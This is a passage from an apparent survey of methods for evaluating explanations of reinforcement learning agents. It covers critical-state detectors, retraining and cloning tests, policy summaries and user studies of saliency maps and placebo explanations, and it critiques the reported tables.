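In *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) find critical states without access to the agent's actions. One network predicts the return from the frames of an episode. A second network, the detector, gives each frame a weight between 0 and 1. They train the detector so that the weighted frames still predict the return, the weights are small overall, and the frames left out predict it badly.

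This is close to an insertion and deletion test on the predictor, which is a different network from the agent. A frame can predict the return without being a moment when the agent's choice of action matters. For example, once the ball has passed the paddle in Pong, the frame predicts a lost point perfectly, but no action can save the point. The detector therefore needs a separate test on the agent.

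Liu and colleagues tested it by disturbing the agent's actions in the 30 highest-ranked states of Pong. They also included a random control and tried the detector on agents that it had not seen in training. These are the changes in winning rate:

| Agent under attack | 30 random states | Detector trained on one agent | Detector trained on several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | −54.88 | −77.67 | −85.90 |
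| New random seed | −63.32 | −30.67 | −85.45 |
| Different amount of training | −50.23 | −30.57 | −83.72 |
| Different network design | −49.85 | −39.55 | −76.50 |

(The paper prints the first figure without a minus sign, which is almost certainly a misprint.) The states picked by a detector trained on one agent beat random states for that agent but do worse than random states for every other kind of agent. Training on several agents fixes this, at least in Pong. So either critical states depend on the agent as well as the game, or the detector learned visual cues that appear only in one agent's episodes.

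The random control also helps us interpret older results. In Guo and colleagues' attack on Pong, EDGE lowered the winning rate by 65 points, and four competing methods lowered it by 20 to 30. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, thirty random states lowered it by 55. The two experiments may have used different agents, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but a drop of 30 points in Pong is weak evidence that a method found the critical moments.

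### Training on the test

StateMask has an advantage over EDGE and value functions in its fidelity test because its training measures nearly the same thing. The mask learns where random actions leave the return unchanged, and the test applies the same random actions at the remaining steps to check whether the return changes. EDGE learns only from recordings of normal play, and a value function exists to help the agent learn.

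This is fine if the user wants to know where random actions would do the most damage, but it is weaker evidence that StateMask best identifies the decisions that matter in general. A fairer comparison would score all the methods with a replacement that the mask was not trained with, such as repeating the last action. The attacks in new games have the same limitation, because they also use random actions. A later method, RICE, offers a different kind of test by retraining the agent from the critical states.

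### One changed action leads to unfamiliar states

A replayed game contains only states that the game can really produce, which is an advantage over blacked-out pixels. But the agent may never have seen some of those states. Suppose a driving agent always stays in the middle of its lane during training. One random turn of the wheel on an empty, straight road puts the car near the verge, where the agent has no experience, and it crashes. The test marks that step as critical, although any competent driver would have steered back.

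The loss of return is real, and a developer would want to know about it. But it comes from the agent's inability to recover from the disturbance, which could make almost any step on the road look critical. Randomising an equally long run of steps elsewhere would show whether the highlighted steps are special. A tester could also let a more robust agent finish the episode. If the return recovers, the problem was how the original agent drove after the disturbance.

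Pouget and colleagues see some benefit in visiting unusual states, since their method can then rank decisions there too. That helps a user who wants to know how the agent behaves in those states, but it doesn't identify which decisions mattered in an ordinary episode.

### Two chances to rescue the episode

Suppose an agent must collect a key to win, and it passes two keys on its way to the door. If we replace its action at either key, it still gets the other one, so each step has an effect of zero by itself. But replacing both actions loses the game. Duplicate features cause the same problem in a deletion test.

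McNamee and Chockler's measure replaces one action at a time, so both steps score zero. McNamee and Chockler leave combinations of decisions to future work. Fault localisation can detect the two steps because it replaces many actions in the same episode. If each of the two actions is independently replaced half the time, the agent wins three-quarters of the episodes. It followed its policy at the first key in two-thirds of the wins and none of the losses, so that step gets a Tarantula score of 1, the highest possible. The step at the second key gets the same score.

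StateMask also randomises several steps together, but it can preserve the return by leaving just one key's step unrandomised. It may then mark that step as critical and the other key's step as unimportant, even though which one it leaves alone depends only on chance.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, which arises when a good decision and a bad one cancel out. If an agent earns a point at one step and loses one at another, and random actions would do neither, randomising both steps leaves the return unchanged. The mask can then mark both steps as unimportant, although a developer would want to know about both.

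## What can a policy trained on the highlighted states tell us?

Randomising an agent's actions at the highlighted steps shows how much its performance depends on those decisions. A researcher can also test the highlighted states by training a new policy on them. If they capture what matters in the agent's behaviour, this policy should do better than one trained on the same number of randomly chosen states.

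The simplest version uses behavioural cloning, which trains a new policy to copy recorded state-action pairs by supervised learning:

1. Record the original agent's states and actions over many episodes.
2. Train a new policy on the $k$ pairs that the explanation ranks highest.
3. Train another policy on $k$ random pairs.
4. Repeat both several times, because training is partly random, and compare the results.

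This is KAR with states in place of pixels, and it also measures a new model instead of the original.

A policy trained on the states that a faithful explanation highlights can perform worse than one trained on random states. Suppose a driving agent's return depends mainly on its turns at junctions, and an explanation correctly highlights 50 of them. A policy trained on only those 50 states has no examples of driving straight, so it may turn off a straight road within seconds. A policy trained on 50 random states will miss turns, but it may get further because most of its examples are of driving straight.

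### Agreement and return

We can score the new policy $\hat\pi$ by how often it chooses the same action as the original policy $\pi$, or by how well it plays:

$$\text{agreement} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat\pi(s) = \pi(s))\right], \qquad \text{return} = \mathbb{E}[G \mid \hat\pi \text{ chooses every action}]$$

Here $s \sim \pi$ means the states come from the original policy's episodes, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the two actions match and 0 otherwise.

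The two scores can rank clones in opposite orders. Suppose an episode has 200 steps and three possible actions, and only 10 of the steps affect the return. A clone that is wrong only at those 10 steps has 95% agreement but loses the game, while a clone that is right at those 10 and acts at random elsewhere has about 37% agreement and wins.

*Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and Tan, 2023) reports both scores for simple "student" policies that copy agents trained on two small StarCraft II battles, one with three units on each side and one with eight. Most of the students are decision trees, and the other two are a nearest-neighbours model and a support vector machine. The trees were trained with three methods. DAGGER uses all the recorded states, VIPER favours states with a large gap in Q-values, and FIPE, the paper's own method, adds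 a penalty for disagreeing with the original agent.

| Student | Agreement, 3 units | Win rate, 3 units | Agreement, 8 units | Win rate, 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAGGER, tree | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| VIPER, tree | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| FIPE, tree | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| FIPE, nearest neighbours | 92.3% | 94.4% | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

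In the larger battle, the students' agreement with the original agent varies by less than 3 percentage points, while their win rates range from almost zero to 79%. The student with the highest agreement wins only a quarter of its games. Liu and colleagues attribute the low win rates to how little a decision tree can express, but that doesn't explain why a tree had the highest agreement. The last three rows of the table use the same training method, so they also show how much the result depends on the learner.

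VIPER comes closest to training a policy on highlighted states. It favours states with a large gap, which, for an agent that always picks its best action, is the difference between the best and worst Q-values used to measure a state's importance. Compared with DAGGER, favouring these states made no real difference in the small battle and gave much worse results in the large one. Liu and colleagues think this happened because the high-gap states resemble each other, so VIPER discards many useful examples. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method and has no control that discards the same number of states at random, but its result is consistent with the driving example.

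Agreement can also overstate how well a clone performs, because cloning errors compound. A clone with 98% agreement will differ from the original about 20 times in 1,000 steps, and any of these differences can lead to a state that the original never visited. The clone has no examples to copy there, so it is more likely to make another mistake. Agreement measured on the original's own episodes doesn't capture these further mistakes, but the return reflects their effect. DAGGER reduces the problem by letting the clone choose some of the actions during data collection and recording what the original would have done in the resulting states. In a test of an explanation, however, this would add states to the training data that the explanation never highlighted.

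### Retraining on different parts of the demonstrations

*Explaining Imitation Learning through Frames* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses retraining to make an importance map as well as to test it. Its method, R2RISE, applies RISE's random masks to a set of demonstrations, treated as one large image with a row for each demonstration and a column for each moment. For each mask, it trains a new policy on the remaining frames and has that policy play the game. It then scores each frame as RISE scores a pixel, but uses the average return of the retrained policies instead of the classifier's score.

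A skilled agent provided the demonstrations by playing two Atari games, Breakout and BeamRider (in which the player shoots down enemy ships). Each game had 20 demonstrations of 1,000 steps, with the score display hidden so the learners could not pick up false cues from it. The researchers divided the demonstrations into blocks of 10 frames, 2,000 per game, and gave every frame in a block the same importance.

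Zheng and colleagues used two learners, behavioural cloning and GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning). GAIL trains a second network to distinguish the policy's play from the demonstrations, and rewards the policy when that network misclassifies its play. For each learner they planned five removal levels, from 10% to 90%, and five random seeds, with 100 retrained models for each combination. That adds up to 2,500 models per learner and game. They concede that the method is impractical if training one model takes days.

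To test the maps, Zheng and colleagues trained some policies on the highest-ranked frames and others on an equal number of the lowest-ranked frames. In BeamRider, the policies trained on the highest-ranked frames always did better. In Breakout, they did clearly better until the training set contained about 60% of the data, after which the results fluctuated. The researchers suspect that half of the data is enough to learn Breakout and that the extra frames do some harm.

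The lead should shrink anyway once each set contains more than half of the frames, because the two sets then overlap. At 60%, they share a third of their frames, and at 80% they share three-quarters.

Comparing the best frames with the worst is also an easier test than comparing them with random ones. A map could pass by ranking a few useless stretches last, even if its top frames were no better than average. Zheng and colleagues include a random control in only one experiment, in which GAIL learned faster from the frames chosen by either map than from random frames. This is better evidence, but it covers only one of the two learners.

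Zheng and colleagues use the returns of retrained policies both to build the map and to test it. The test adds some information, because blocks that are useful separately might be redundant together. But it isn't an independent check, whereas replacing the original agent's actions at the highlighted moments would be. The test shows that the map identifies useful training data, which is what R2RISE is designed to do, but it helps little in explaining why a finished policy acts as it does.

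The experiment with GAIL supports this reading, since GAIL did about as well with the frames chosen by the cloning map as with those chosen by its own. Zheng and colleagues see a practical benefit, because cloning is faster and could stand in for a slower learner. The result also suggests that the maps describe the demonstrations more than they describe either learner.

### Summaries chosen for a particular learner

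The choice of learner matters much more when the learner sees only a few states. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, studied policy summaries, which are small sets of state-action pairs meant to show how an agent behaves in general. They chose the summary $T$ that lets a learner $M$ reconstruct the agent's policy $\pi$ as well as possible:

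$$\max_{T}\ \rho\left(\hat\pi(T, M),\ \pi\right) \quad \text{with } |T| = k$$

Here $\rho$ measures how similar the two policies are and $k$ is the number of pairs in the summary.

They compared two kinds of learner. One, an imitation learner, predicts the agent's action in a new state from its actions in similar states, without modeling a goal. For this learner, they built the summary one state-action pair at a time, always adding the pair that left the fewest wrong predictions in states outside the summary.

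The other learner uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers the rewards the agent is pursuing and then works out how to pursue them. Each action in the summary rules out some possible rewards. If the agent chose $a$ over $a'$ in state $s$, the reward weights $w$ must satisfy

$$w^{\top}\left(\mu(s,a) - \mu(s,a')\right) \geq 0$$

where $\mu(s,a)$ counts the features the agent can expect to meet after taking action $a$, such as tiles of each colour. For example, if the agent takes a detour around a red tile, stepping on red can't be worth more than the detour. The researchers picked short sequences of actions that together rule out as many wrong rewards as the whole policy does.

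They tested both kinds of summary in three settings: a 9×9 grid with coloured tiles worth between −100 and 100 points, a small version of Pac-Man, and a simulator of HIV treatment in which the agent decides whether to give each of two drugs. These are the shares of unseen states in which the learner predicted the right action, for the summaries that Lage and colleagues later showed to people:

| Summary chosen for | HIV, imitation learner | HIV, IRL learner | Grid, imitation learner | Grid, IRL learner |
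|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| IRL | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.91 |

In the grid, one learner predicted 91% of the agent's actions from the 24-state summary, while the imitation learner predicted only 24% from the same states. A researcher who used only the imitation learner would have rejected a very good summary.

These four summaries exaggerate the difference a little, because Lage and colleagues picked ones that showed the pattern. But matching the summary to the learner also gave better results on average over 75 runs, with two exceptions. In Pac-Man, the IRL learner did about as well with either summary. In the HIV simulator, the imitation learner predicted actions poorly from one IRL summary but still achieved nearly the same value as the original policy, so agreement and return diverged there too.

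The results seem to conflict with the finding that GAIL could use a map made for behavioural cloning. However, GAIL and behavioural cloning both copy behaviour, and both had thousands of frames to learn from. The learners in this study had 12 or 24 states and reasoned about them in very different ways.

### How people reconstruct a policy

Lage and colleagues then gave the summaries to 147 people, recruited online, to find out which kind of learner people resemble. Each person saw one summary from either the HIV simulator or the grid, predicted the agent's action in nine new states, and described how they had decided.

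In the HIV task, 78% of participants described imitation, such as looking for the most similar blood test, and only one described inferring a goal. Participants who saw the imitation summary predicted 45% of the actions correctly, compared with 33% for the IRL summary and 25% for guessing. The layout may have contributed to this gap because the imitation summary showed separate states, while the IRL summary showed sequences.

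In the grid task, 27% of participants described inferring a goal, 15% described imitation, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. One participant thought the agent was "always working towards a blue square". The type of summary made no significant difference. Accuracy was 38% with imitation summaries and 37% with IRL summaries, compared with 20% for guessing. People who described a goal were right 66% of the time, and those who described imitation 27%. The researchers did not assign these strategies, so people who understood the task better may have been more likely to look for a goal.

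People did much worse than learners matched to their summaries, which got between 67% and 100% of the same test states right. This was partly because people used different features. Some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it navigated only by tile colour. A summary that works for a computer model of the user may therefore fail with real users, even if the model gets their general strategy right.

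### Restarting training from critical states

A learner can also practise from the highlighted states instead of copying the actions taken there. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this to improve agents that have stopped getting better. Some training episodes start in the usual place. Each of the others starts from the most critical state in a run of the original agent, which a version of StateMask identifies. The agent also gets a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. If the critical states are well chosen, its return should rise.

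The control uses the same procedure but starts from random states that the agent visited. These are the average returns before and after the extra training (higher is better, including for the negative scores):

| Task | Before | Ordinary further training | RICE, random states | RICE, critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3559.4 | 3638.8 | 3649.0 | 3663.9 |
| Walker2d | 3768.8 | 3965.6 | 3969.6 | 3982.8 |
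| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.11 | −2.66 |
| HalfCheetah | 2024.1 | 2133.3 | 2132.0 | 2138.9 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.36 | 14.93 | 15.09 | 16.56 |
| Network defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −25.94 | −20.02 |
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 11.72 | 17.03 |
| Disguising malware | 42.20 | 49.33 | 48.60 | 57.53 |

Critical states give the best result in every task, but their lead over random states varies greatly. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, random states produce 86% of the improvement that critical states do, and the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. In driving, random states raise the return by 1.4 and critical states by 6.7. Cheng and colleagues say that their explanation significantly outperforms the random one. That claim is fair for driving, mining and network defence but too strong for Hopper.

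Practising only from critical states works badly. Extra training with an earlier method that did this lowered the driving agent's return to 7.62 and the network defence agent's to −26.98. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and found that it was usually best to start a quarter or half of the episodes from critical states and the rest from ordinary ones.

RICE's version of StateMask raises a further doubt. To simplify training, Cheng and colleagues train the mask to maximise the masked agent's return, with a bonus for each randomised action. They justify this by assuming that, in every state, random actions are on average no better than the agent's own. But RICE is for agents that still make mistakes, and the assumption could fail in a state where the agent regularly makes a bad one. In the original StateMask work, a mask that maximised return hid a weak agent's mistakes by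 replacing them with random actions. The problem seems small in these eight tasks, since choosing the starting states with the original StateMask gave almost the same returns.

A gain in return shows that the chosen states were useful for further learning, but not that they affected the original agent's return. Suppose an agent always walks past a narrow shortcut. A single random action there almost never takes the agent through it, so StateMask would rate the state as unimportant, but practising there could teach the agent to use the shortcut and raise its return a lot. A faithful explanation can also look useless in this test because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, an agent may already choose the best action in a critical state and so gain little from practising there.

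### Running an explanation as an agent

If an explanation says what an agent does in each situation, a tester can follow it as a set of rules, without training a new policy. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, do this with written explanations such as "I do this action when the signal is low and the tilt is high". Their method has four steps:

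1. Convert each feature into levels, such as low, medium and high, and list the combinations that commonly accompany each action.
2. Turn each combination into a rule. If the same combination appears under several actions, choose the action that the agent took most often in that situation.
3. If no rule covers a state, use the rule with the most similar conditions.
4. Compare the rules' choices with the agent's recorded actions, then let the rules act in the environment.

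In CartPole, a balancing task with two actions, the rules agreed with the agent 73% of the time on average but earned only 17% of the highest return recorded for that task. Terra and colleagues explain that a few mistakes in critical states can decide the outcome. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car must climb a hill, the best versions of the rules agreed with the agent about 93% of the time and sometimes finished the task.

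The researchers also tested an industrial simulation in which an agent tilts mobile-phone antennas to improve reception. The highest possible reward is 1 per step:

| Rules | Agreement | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Older explanation method, two levels per feature | 72.0% | 0.527 |
| New method, two levels | 70.4% | 0.544 |
| New method, six levels | 78.9% | 0.497 |
| New method, six levels, adjusted to improve agreement | 80.2% | 0.505 |
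| Original agent | | 0.554 |

Both sets of rules with low agreement earn more than both sets with high agreement, and the set with the lowest agreement earns the most. The two-level rules from the new method are the best choice for replacing the agent, but the adjusted six-level rules are better for describing what it does, even though they perform worse.

All the rewards are close to the original agent's, which may be due more to the task than to the rules. The comparison doesn't include a simple baseline, such as never moving the antennas, so we don't know how much reward an agent could earn without any explanation.

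Running the rules is a stricter test than asking whether the text sounds right, because the text must specify an action in every situation. But converting the text into rules adds choices that are not in the text, including what to do when conditions overlap or no rule applies. When the rules fail, the conversion may be at fault rather than the explanation.

### Can policies that act alike use different features?

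Even a perfect clone may depend on different features from the original. Suppose a warehouse robot drives through a door whenever it opens, and a green light comes on whenever the door is open. One clone could respond to the door and another to the light. As long as the light works, both agree with the original 100% of the time and earn the same return.

The Rashomon effect is the existence of many equally good models that work differently inside. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) looked for it in policies in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. They calculated the best policy for a simulated taxi that had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel, then trained 100 clones of it on the same data, each from different random starting weights. They compared the clones with a model checker, a program that works out every state a policy can reach and the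 probability of every transition. This determines exactly whether two policies behave alike in the task, which a sample of episodes could only estimate.

Of the 100 clones, 82 behaved identically and always completed the five jobs. Gross and colleagues ranked the ten input features for each clone by gradient saliency, and many of the rankings differed, though modestly. In the 21 clones whose rankings they list, the same four features always rank highest: a flag called "done", the fuel level and the taxi's two coordinates. The flag is always first, but the order of the other three varies.

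The rankings alone don't show that the clones rely on different features. The "done" flag ranks first, but if it changes only at the end of an episode, as its name suggests, it can't influence any choice during the five jobs. The rankings also average over every state in the training data, while the model checker compares only the states the taxi can reach in the task. Two clones might act differently in states outside the task, and that alone could change their rankings.

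Gross and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the clones differ inside by asking five of them to complete more jobs than before. These are the probabilities of success:

| Clone | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

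Policies that were indistinguishable over five jobs had success rates that ranged from 0 to 100% over seven jobs. The experiment doesn't show that the saliency rankings predicted which policies would fail, so the differences in the rankings may be unrelated to the failures.

These results make it risky to explain an agent by examining a clone of it. Even if the clone agreed perfectly with the original robot in the warehouse, that would not show whether the original responds to the door or the light. To find out, a tester would have to switch off the light while the original robot is running.

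## Can people judge whether an explanation is faithful?

Researchers use people to test explanations in two ways. Some compare an explanation with data that people produced earlier, such as boxes drawn around objects or recordings of where players looked. Others show people the explanation, then ask what they think of it or measure what they can do with it. Agreement with human data is weak evidence of faithfulness. Showing explanations to people can provide stronger evidence, but only if researchers know what the model depends on and give some participants a false explanation.

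### Comparing explanations with human data

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) mentions two common measures for image classifiers. The pointing game checks whether the map's highest score falls on the annotated object. Bounding-box overlap compares the highlighted area with a box that a person drew around the object. For game-playing agents, *Atari-HEAD* (2019) contains recordings of human gaze and actions in 20 Atari games. A tester could also ask experts to mark the decisive moments of an episode and compare these with the critical states in an explanation.

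All of these comparisons measure plausibility, because people and models can solve the same task using different cues, as with the watermark in the horse pictures. For example, an expert marking the key moments in a game of Pong might choose a fast return, but if the agent handles fast shots easily and often misses slow ones, a faithful explanation will mark other moments.

Jacovi and Goldberg add that a test of faithfulness has to work when the model is wrong, whereas human labels describe what the model should have used. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls implausible explanations the really useful ones. That is true of the watermark map, but an implausible map can also be unfaithful. Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation between faithfulness and plausibility, so measuring one can't replace measuring the other.

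### Human gaze and agents' saliency maps

*Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compares human gaze with agents' saliency maps in six Atari games. The researchers trained the agents with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and made the maps by blurring one small region of the image at a time. The agents made mistakes that expert players don't, which led them into situations the recorded gaze did not cover. So the researchers trained another network to predict where an expert would look. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.562 with real gaze.

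On 100 frames per game, the correlation between the agents' maps and predicted human gaze averaged 0.170 before training and 0.320 after. This similarity and the game score rose together during training, with an average correlation of 0.813.

The agents apparently came to depend more on things that players look at. But these numbers don't test the saliency method, which was the same throughout. Agreement nearly doubled because the agents changed, and we have no reason to think the maps became twice as faithful. A faithful map of an untrained network should show whatever affects its random calculations, even if no player would look there.

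Guo and colleagues also examined frames from just before an agent lost a life. The maps resembled human gaze less than usual in Montezuma's Revenge, but more than usual in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest. In one Ms. Pac-Man frame, the agent's map and the human map both marked the player and a nearby ghost, and the agent then ran into the ghost. Guo and colleagues use this contrast to separate failures of perception from bad decisions. This use of gaze data is reasonable, but it assumes that the maps are faithful.

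Gaze also doesn't capture everything people use, because players can remember an object without looking at it. When the researchers trained agents to give distant rewards almost full weight, the Breakout map concentrated on the number of lives left, which people rarely look at. A simple correlation penalises the map for this, so the researchers added a second measure that mainly penalises a map for missing places where people looked.

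Human gaze is the right standard for a model that is meant to look at the screen as people do. *CR-Eyes* (2026) presents such a model for Atari games. The model fixates on the upper-left point where the player's character appears, while people mostly look at the centre, and this mismatch is a shortcoming of the model.

### What ratings measure

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes a typical rating study. In it, 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated saliency maps from 1 to 5 on statements including that the explanation gave enough information to understand the model's decision and that they trusted the classification. The students saw an image and a map but not the model's calculations, so despite their expertise they could only judge whether the map looked like a good reason for the classification.

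*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) cites a finding that even meaningless numbers, presented as an explanation, led both AI experts and non-experts to trust a system too much.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested whether ratings can reveal that an explanation is empty. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for hypothetical Americans to start claiming Social Security, the state pension. During ten practice problems, a third of the participants got no explanation of the right answer. Another third got a placebo, such as a statement that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The rest got an informative explanation, such as that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Everyone then solved ten more problems without help.

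| Explanation | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebo | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Informative | 2.95 | 2.52 |

The informative group did significantly better than the placebo group in the test. It also earned significantly larger bonuses than the group without explanations and made fewer errors, though the difference in errors was not quite significant. Yet the placebo and informative groups' satisfaction with the AI assistant differed by no more than half a point on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction with the practice section was more closely related to how well people did than to which explanation they got.

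This is good evidence that people can be satisfied with an empty explanation, but it doesn't show how they respond to a false one, because the placebos were true. The explanations also taught a task, whereas an attribution describes what a network used. The researchers think their results may apply most strongly to teaching systems.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) also found differences between ratings and performance when people judged updates to an agent. Participants were best at judging whether an update had helped when they saw demonstrations chosen to bring out contrasts, but they gave a different set of demonstrations the highest rating for linking their feedback to the agent's behaviour.

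### Replacing opinions with performance

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) recommend measuring whether an explanation changes what people can do. For debugging, they suggest asking participants to predict an agent's next action, overall goal or next sub-goal, or to find a change to the situation that would alter its action. For people working alongside an agent, they suggest measuring the team's score and how often the person and agent get in each other's way. Response time can supplement either kind of test, but it is very noisy.

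"Objective" here means that researchers observe people's performance. *XRL-Bench* (2024) uses the word for tests that involve no people, so two papers that recommend objective evaluation may be recommending opposite things.

Each task also limits which explanations a researcher can test. If participants have to predict an agent's next action, the explanation can't mention that action. Gyevnar and Towers suggest including a group that gets no explanation, or only a description of the next action, to measure how well people do without an account of the agent's reasons.

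Other studies ask people to choose between agents. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), participants choose which of two Pac-Man agents they would want to play for them to achieve a given goal. This measures whether their trust is justified without asking how much they trust an agent. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) compares videos of selected moments with a useful control, videos of moments sampled uniformly from the agent's play.

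Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, used goal prediction to evaluate explanations. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. The study had 100 participants and four kinds of explanation. Each participant answered four questions with each kind, choosing the agent's goal from a list. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The ratings run from 1 to 5.

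| Explanation | Correct goal | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of expected rewards | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Participants found the description of the next action almost as easy to understand as the video, but it helped them far less. When they were "very confident" in an answer based on it, they were right only 20.8% of the time. With the rewards chart, participants did well mainly for the agent that tried to lose a life, because that agent's expected rewards were negative. For the other three goals, their accuracy was close to chance.

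SARFA had done well in Huber and colleagues' insertion tests, including on Ms. Pac-Man. That is compatible with its result here because SARFA marks what affects the next action, whereas the participants had to name the agent's goal for the whole game. Towers and colleagues suggest that people misread a saliency map when the features they consider important for a goal differ from those the network relies on. Participants most often said that the agent trying to lose a life wanted to eat dots.

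The low score is therefore weak evidence that SARFA's maps are unfaithful. The video's high score also doesn't show that it identifies the right features, because the video doesn't indicate which features are important.

### The counterfactual-trajectories study

An accurate explanation can also mislead people about situations it doesn't cover. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, trained an agent to reach a goal in a grid of four connected rooms. It usually succeeded when it started in the top-left room but failed when it started in the room used for testing. Participants recruited online watched ten videos of one of three types:

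- random videos of the agent starting in its usual room
- "critical" videos, also from the usual room, containing the states where the agent was most certain of its action
- "counterfactual" videos, in which another policy first led the agent to a varied set of places and the agent then took over

In the first task, participants saw the agent in the test room and chose which of three continuations showed its actual behaviour. In the second, they predicted whether an agent would succeed from a given starting state. Each participant answered ten questions.

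| Videos | Right behaviour | People | Right prediction of success | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% | 10 | 63.15% | 19 |
| Critical | 14.58% | 10 | 64.11% | 17 |
| Counterfactual | 36.38% | 10 | 69.04% | 21 |

In the first task, people who watched the counterfactual videos did significantly better than the other two groups, but their score of 36.38% was barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing. The difference came mostly from the other groups scoring below chance, even though their videos were genuine recordings of the agent. Those groups had mostly seen the agent succeed, and one of the wrong answers showed a policy that always succeeded, so many people probably chose it.

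The second task showed no significant difference between the types of video. Each of the two agents could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms equally, a participant who always answered "fail" would have been right 75% of the time, which is better than any group did.

### What else can affect the results?

Small samples make some of these results uncertain. If ten people each guess the answers to ten three-choice questions, they will typically get between 24 and 43 of the 100 right. A score of 36 is therefore no evidence that the counterfactual videos taught people anything, although a score of 4 is far too low to be due to chance.

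Participants' assumptions can also affect their answers. Frost and colleagues noticed that some participants expected an agent that did well in one place to do well everywhere. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, participants who saw only the next action chose "survive" in 144 of 400 answers, although it was the correct answer only 100 times. Choosing it so often raised their accuracy for the surviving agent to 46.5%, so that figure doesn't show that the explanation helped them recognise the agent.

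How an explanation is presented can matter as much as what it says. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared informative and placebo explanations in chess puzzles. People who got informative explanations scored higher on the test, but neither kind of explanation made people more satisfied than having none. The rest of the screen blurred briefly whenever an explanation appeared, and the researchers suspect that this interruption annoyed people.

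A task that is too easy or too hard can hide a real difference between explanations. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) recommends balancing the difficulty, running a small trial first, and registering the planned analysis in advance so that researchers can't search the data for a favourable result. Participants also need to know which question an explanation answers, since they may otherwise reject an accurate explanation. In an example from Elisha and colleagues, fur texture may explain why a classifier chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" but not why it chose "dog" over "cat".

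### Measuring readability without people

Because user studies are expensive, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, use two substitute measures of simulatability, meaning how easily a person could follow a policy's steps from state to action. The time a computer takes to choose an action stands in for the effort of tracing a single decision, and the program's size in bytes stands in for the effort of reading all of it. A large decision tree can score badly on size but well on time, because each decision follows only one path through the tree.

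Kohler and colleagues first rewrite every policy as a plain sequence of operations, because ready-made functions can hide most of the computation. Without this step, policies of very different sizes got nearly the same scores, which contradicts user studies in which people found some decision trees easier to interpret than others. With it, the researchers report conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies. They applied the method to about 40,000 small policies trained to imitate neural networks.

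These measures compare how readable policies are, but not how faithful they are. A short program that misrepresents a network gets the same score as an equally short one that copies it exactly. This doesn't matter if the program replaces the network, but a program used to explain the network needs to behave like it. On simulated robots and Atari games, the small policies on average performed well below the originals.

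### The case for asking people

Gyevnar and Towers argue that explanations are fundamentally for people, so researchers should test them with people. A complete list of a network's weights is perfectly faithful, but it won't help a developer find a bug. A deletion test can't show whether a developer will read a heat map correctly or whether a warning will reach an operator in time. An explanation that helps a researcher find a fault may not help a customer decide when to trust the system, so only a study of the intended users can show whether an explanation helps them.

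Gyevnar and Towers also see a use for people's opinions. People may not adopt a tool they dislike, and comparing users' confidence with their accuracy shows whether an explanation makes them overconfident. On this view, a method has failed if its users still have to guess, even if it passes every deletion test.

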